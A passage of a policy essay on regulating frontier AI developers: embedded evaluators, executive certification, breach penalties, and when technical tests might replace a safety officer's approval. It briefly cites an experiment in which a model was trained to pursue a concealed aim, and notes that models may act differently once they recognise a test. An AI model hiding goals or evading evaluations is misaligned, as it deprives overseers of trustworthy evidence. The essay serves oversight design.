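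OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire fall short of its chief executive's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but notes that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

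Employees may be reluctant to talk to verifiers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, and two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. A law that relied on verifiers would have to protect staff who answer the verifiers' questions.

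There is good reason to require that verifiers get deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. The fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that a verifier without inside access could miss a problem that a verifier with it would find.

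Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That would protect secrets but also split a very small group of experts among companies. Giving the regulator a full report and the public a redacted one seems better, provided the regulator can keep secrets.

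The voluntary evaluators gather evidence, but the companies still decide what to do with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under the rewritten clause, the safety officer could halt the work as soon as a verifier showed her something alarming.

### Personal signatures

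> Every three months, the chief executive and the safety officer shall each certify that they have read the drill results and the override log, and shall list every severe warning still unanswered.

The United States introduced personal certification after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs must sign their companies' quarterly and annual reports, stating that to their knowledge the report is accurate and that they have evaluated internal controls. An executive who willfully makes a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

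An early prosecution showed the weakness of "to their knowledge". The health care company HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had signed the accounts but argued that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, after the act, companies manipulated profits less through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or discounting products to bring sales forward. Auditors find such decisions harder to challenge. An AI developer might likewise keep severe alerts out of its official log by setting the threshold for "severe" too high.

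In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research on Sarbanes-Oxley. They concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the studies weren't enough to firmly attribute this to the act. Even if the act did improve reporting, the signatures may not be the reason, because it also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their controls.

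Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He hadn't made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready.

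In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most firms said the regime had improved behavior, but they were describing themselves to their own supervisor. Penalties for individuals have been rare, and there is little independent evidence that the regime made banks safer.

Under the AI clause, executives must therefore certify both what they know and that they took a specific step, such as reading the log. A chief executive who signs the certification can't later claim that nobody told her about an override. But personal liability may drive capable people away from the safety officer's job, or make the officer hide her own mistakes. The law could punish false statements and skipped steps without punishing an honest misjudgment about a model.

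### What a breach costs

> If work proceeds despite a halt, the developer shall stop the work until the verifier confirms that the officer can halt work again, and shall pay up to 3% of annual revenue. Withholding the log is a separate breach.

Suspension helps keep the expected penalty above the cost of complying, because a developer loses more when the suspended work is more valuable. It can also hurt customers who depend on a model already in use, so regulators may hesitate to impose it. The fine gives them a less drastic option.

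California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows the slower alternative. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Losing those profits would be a serious deterrent, but the state has to prove its case first. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Those claims remain unproven. If the law made withholding the log a breach in itself, a regulator could act on a refusal without first showing what the company was hiding.

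### Principles and rules

The rewritten clause is full of numbers, which some scholars would advise against while practice is changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing a model. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they encourage box-ticking and become outdated more easily than principles. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building regulators' capacity. The law would then probably become more specific over time.

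Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on several assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules may be preferable if those assumptions are wrong. They also say that some requirements could already be rules, and that requirements can differ in how specific they are.

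Methods for detecting misalignment change quickly, so the law should give the officer a principle to apply, such as approving a model only if the evidence gives reasonable assurance that it won't cause severe harm. A rule can specify who may stop a run, since that changes slowly. Rules also suit deadlines, particularly since the incidents of 2026 showed how much damage agents can do in a few hours.

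A thirty-minute deadline that is adequate today may be far too long if agents come to work ten times as fast. The statute could fix the officer's powers and let the regulator adjust the deadlines and drills. Because a regulator under political pressure might weaken them, the statute could let it tighten a deadline quickly but require it to publish its evidence and invite objections before relaxing one.

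### When a technical test can take over

If the organizational duties are meant to apply only until technical safeguards are ready, the law should also specify when they end. An expiry date is the simplest way to do this, but the duties could expire before the safeguards are ready. Congress put an expiry date on a program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The program lapsed in July 2023 because Congress had not renewed it, and federal officials lost the power to inspect or enforce even though the danger had not changed.

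A replacement clause avoids this by making the change depend on evidence:

> For each kind of failure, a technical test shall replace the officer's judgment once the regulator has verified and adopted the test. Until then, the officer's approval remains necessary, and the regulator shall report on progress every three years.

To verify a candidate test, the regulator could have researchers plant known failures in models, as Anthropic did with its concealed aim, and see whether the test finds them. One success would prove little. If a test really missed 5% of such failures, its chance of finding 60 in a row would be

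$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

If a detection method caught 60 planted failures without a miss, that would be fairly strong evidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. Planted failures might still be easier to find than natural ones, and a model might behave differently once it recognized the test. The regulator would also have to check whether test results predict how models behave in real use.

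A technical test could replace the organizational requirements for sycophancy fairly soon, since benchmarks for it already exist, while deception might take much longer. If each failure is handled separately, progress on the easy ones wouldn't remove protection against the hard ones. The power to halt work and the duty to keep a log should remain even after a test replaces the other requirements, because somebody still has to act when a model fails the test.

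### A small number of firms

Regulators have little expertise in misalignment, but running the drills requires less of it than reviewing safety plans. A tester has to understand how a company handles alerts and then time the response. If ten developers each faced ten drills a year, and two people spent two weeks on each drill, the work would take 400 person-weeks, or about nine full-time staff. Judging whether the officer had good reasons for approving a model is much harder and would still require several experienced researchers.

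Having so few firms also creates conflicts of interest. A verifier with three or four clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them, and the same specialists may move between developers, evaluators and the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on any one company. A levy on all developers could pay for it.

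Smaller entrants have the strongest complaint about cost. Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on internal controls were expensive for small public companies, and Peter Iliev found in 2010 that complying made their reported earnings more conservative but on balance reduced their market value. That same year, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit of those controls. If the rewritten clause cost every AI developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 4% for one that brings in $500 million.

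California exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties. That threshold would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and was training a very capable model, but had nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on AI spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover that laboratory and still exempt most start-ups. At their illustrative figure of $1 billion a year, the clause would add at most 2% to a covered developer's AI spending.
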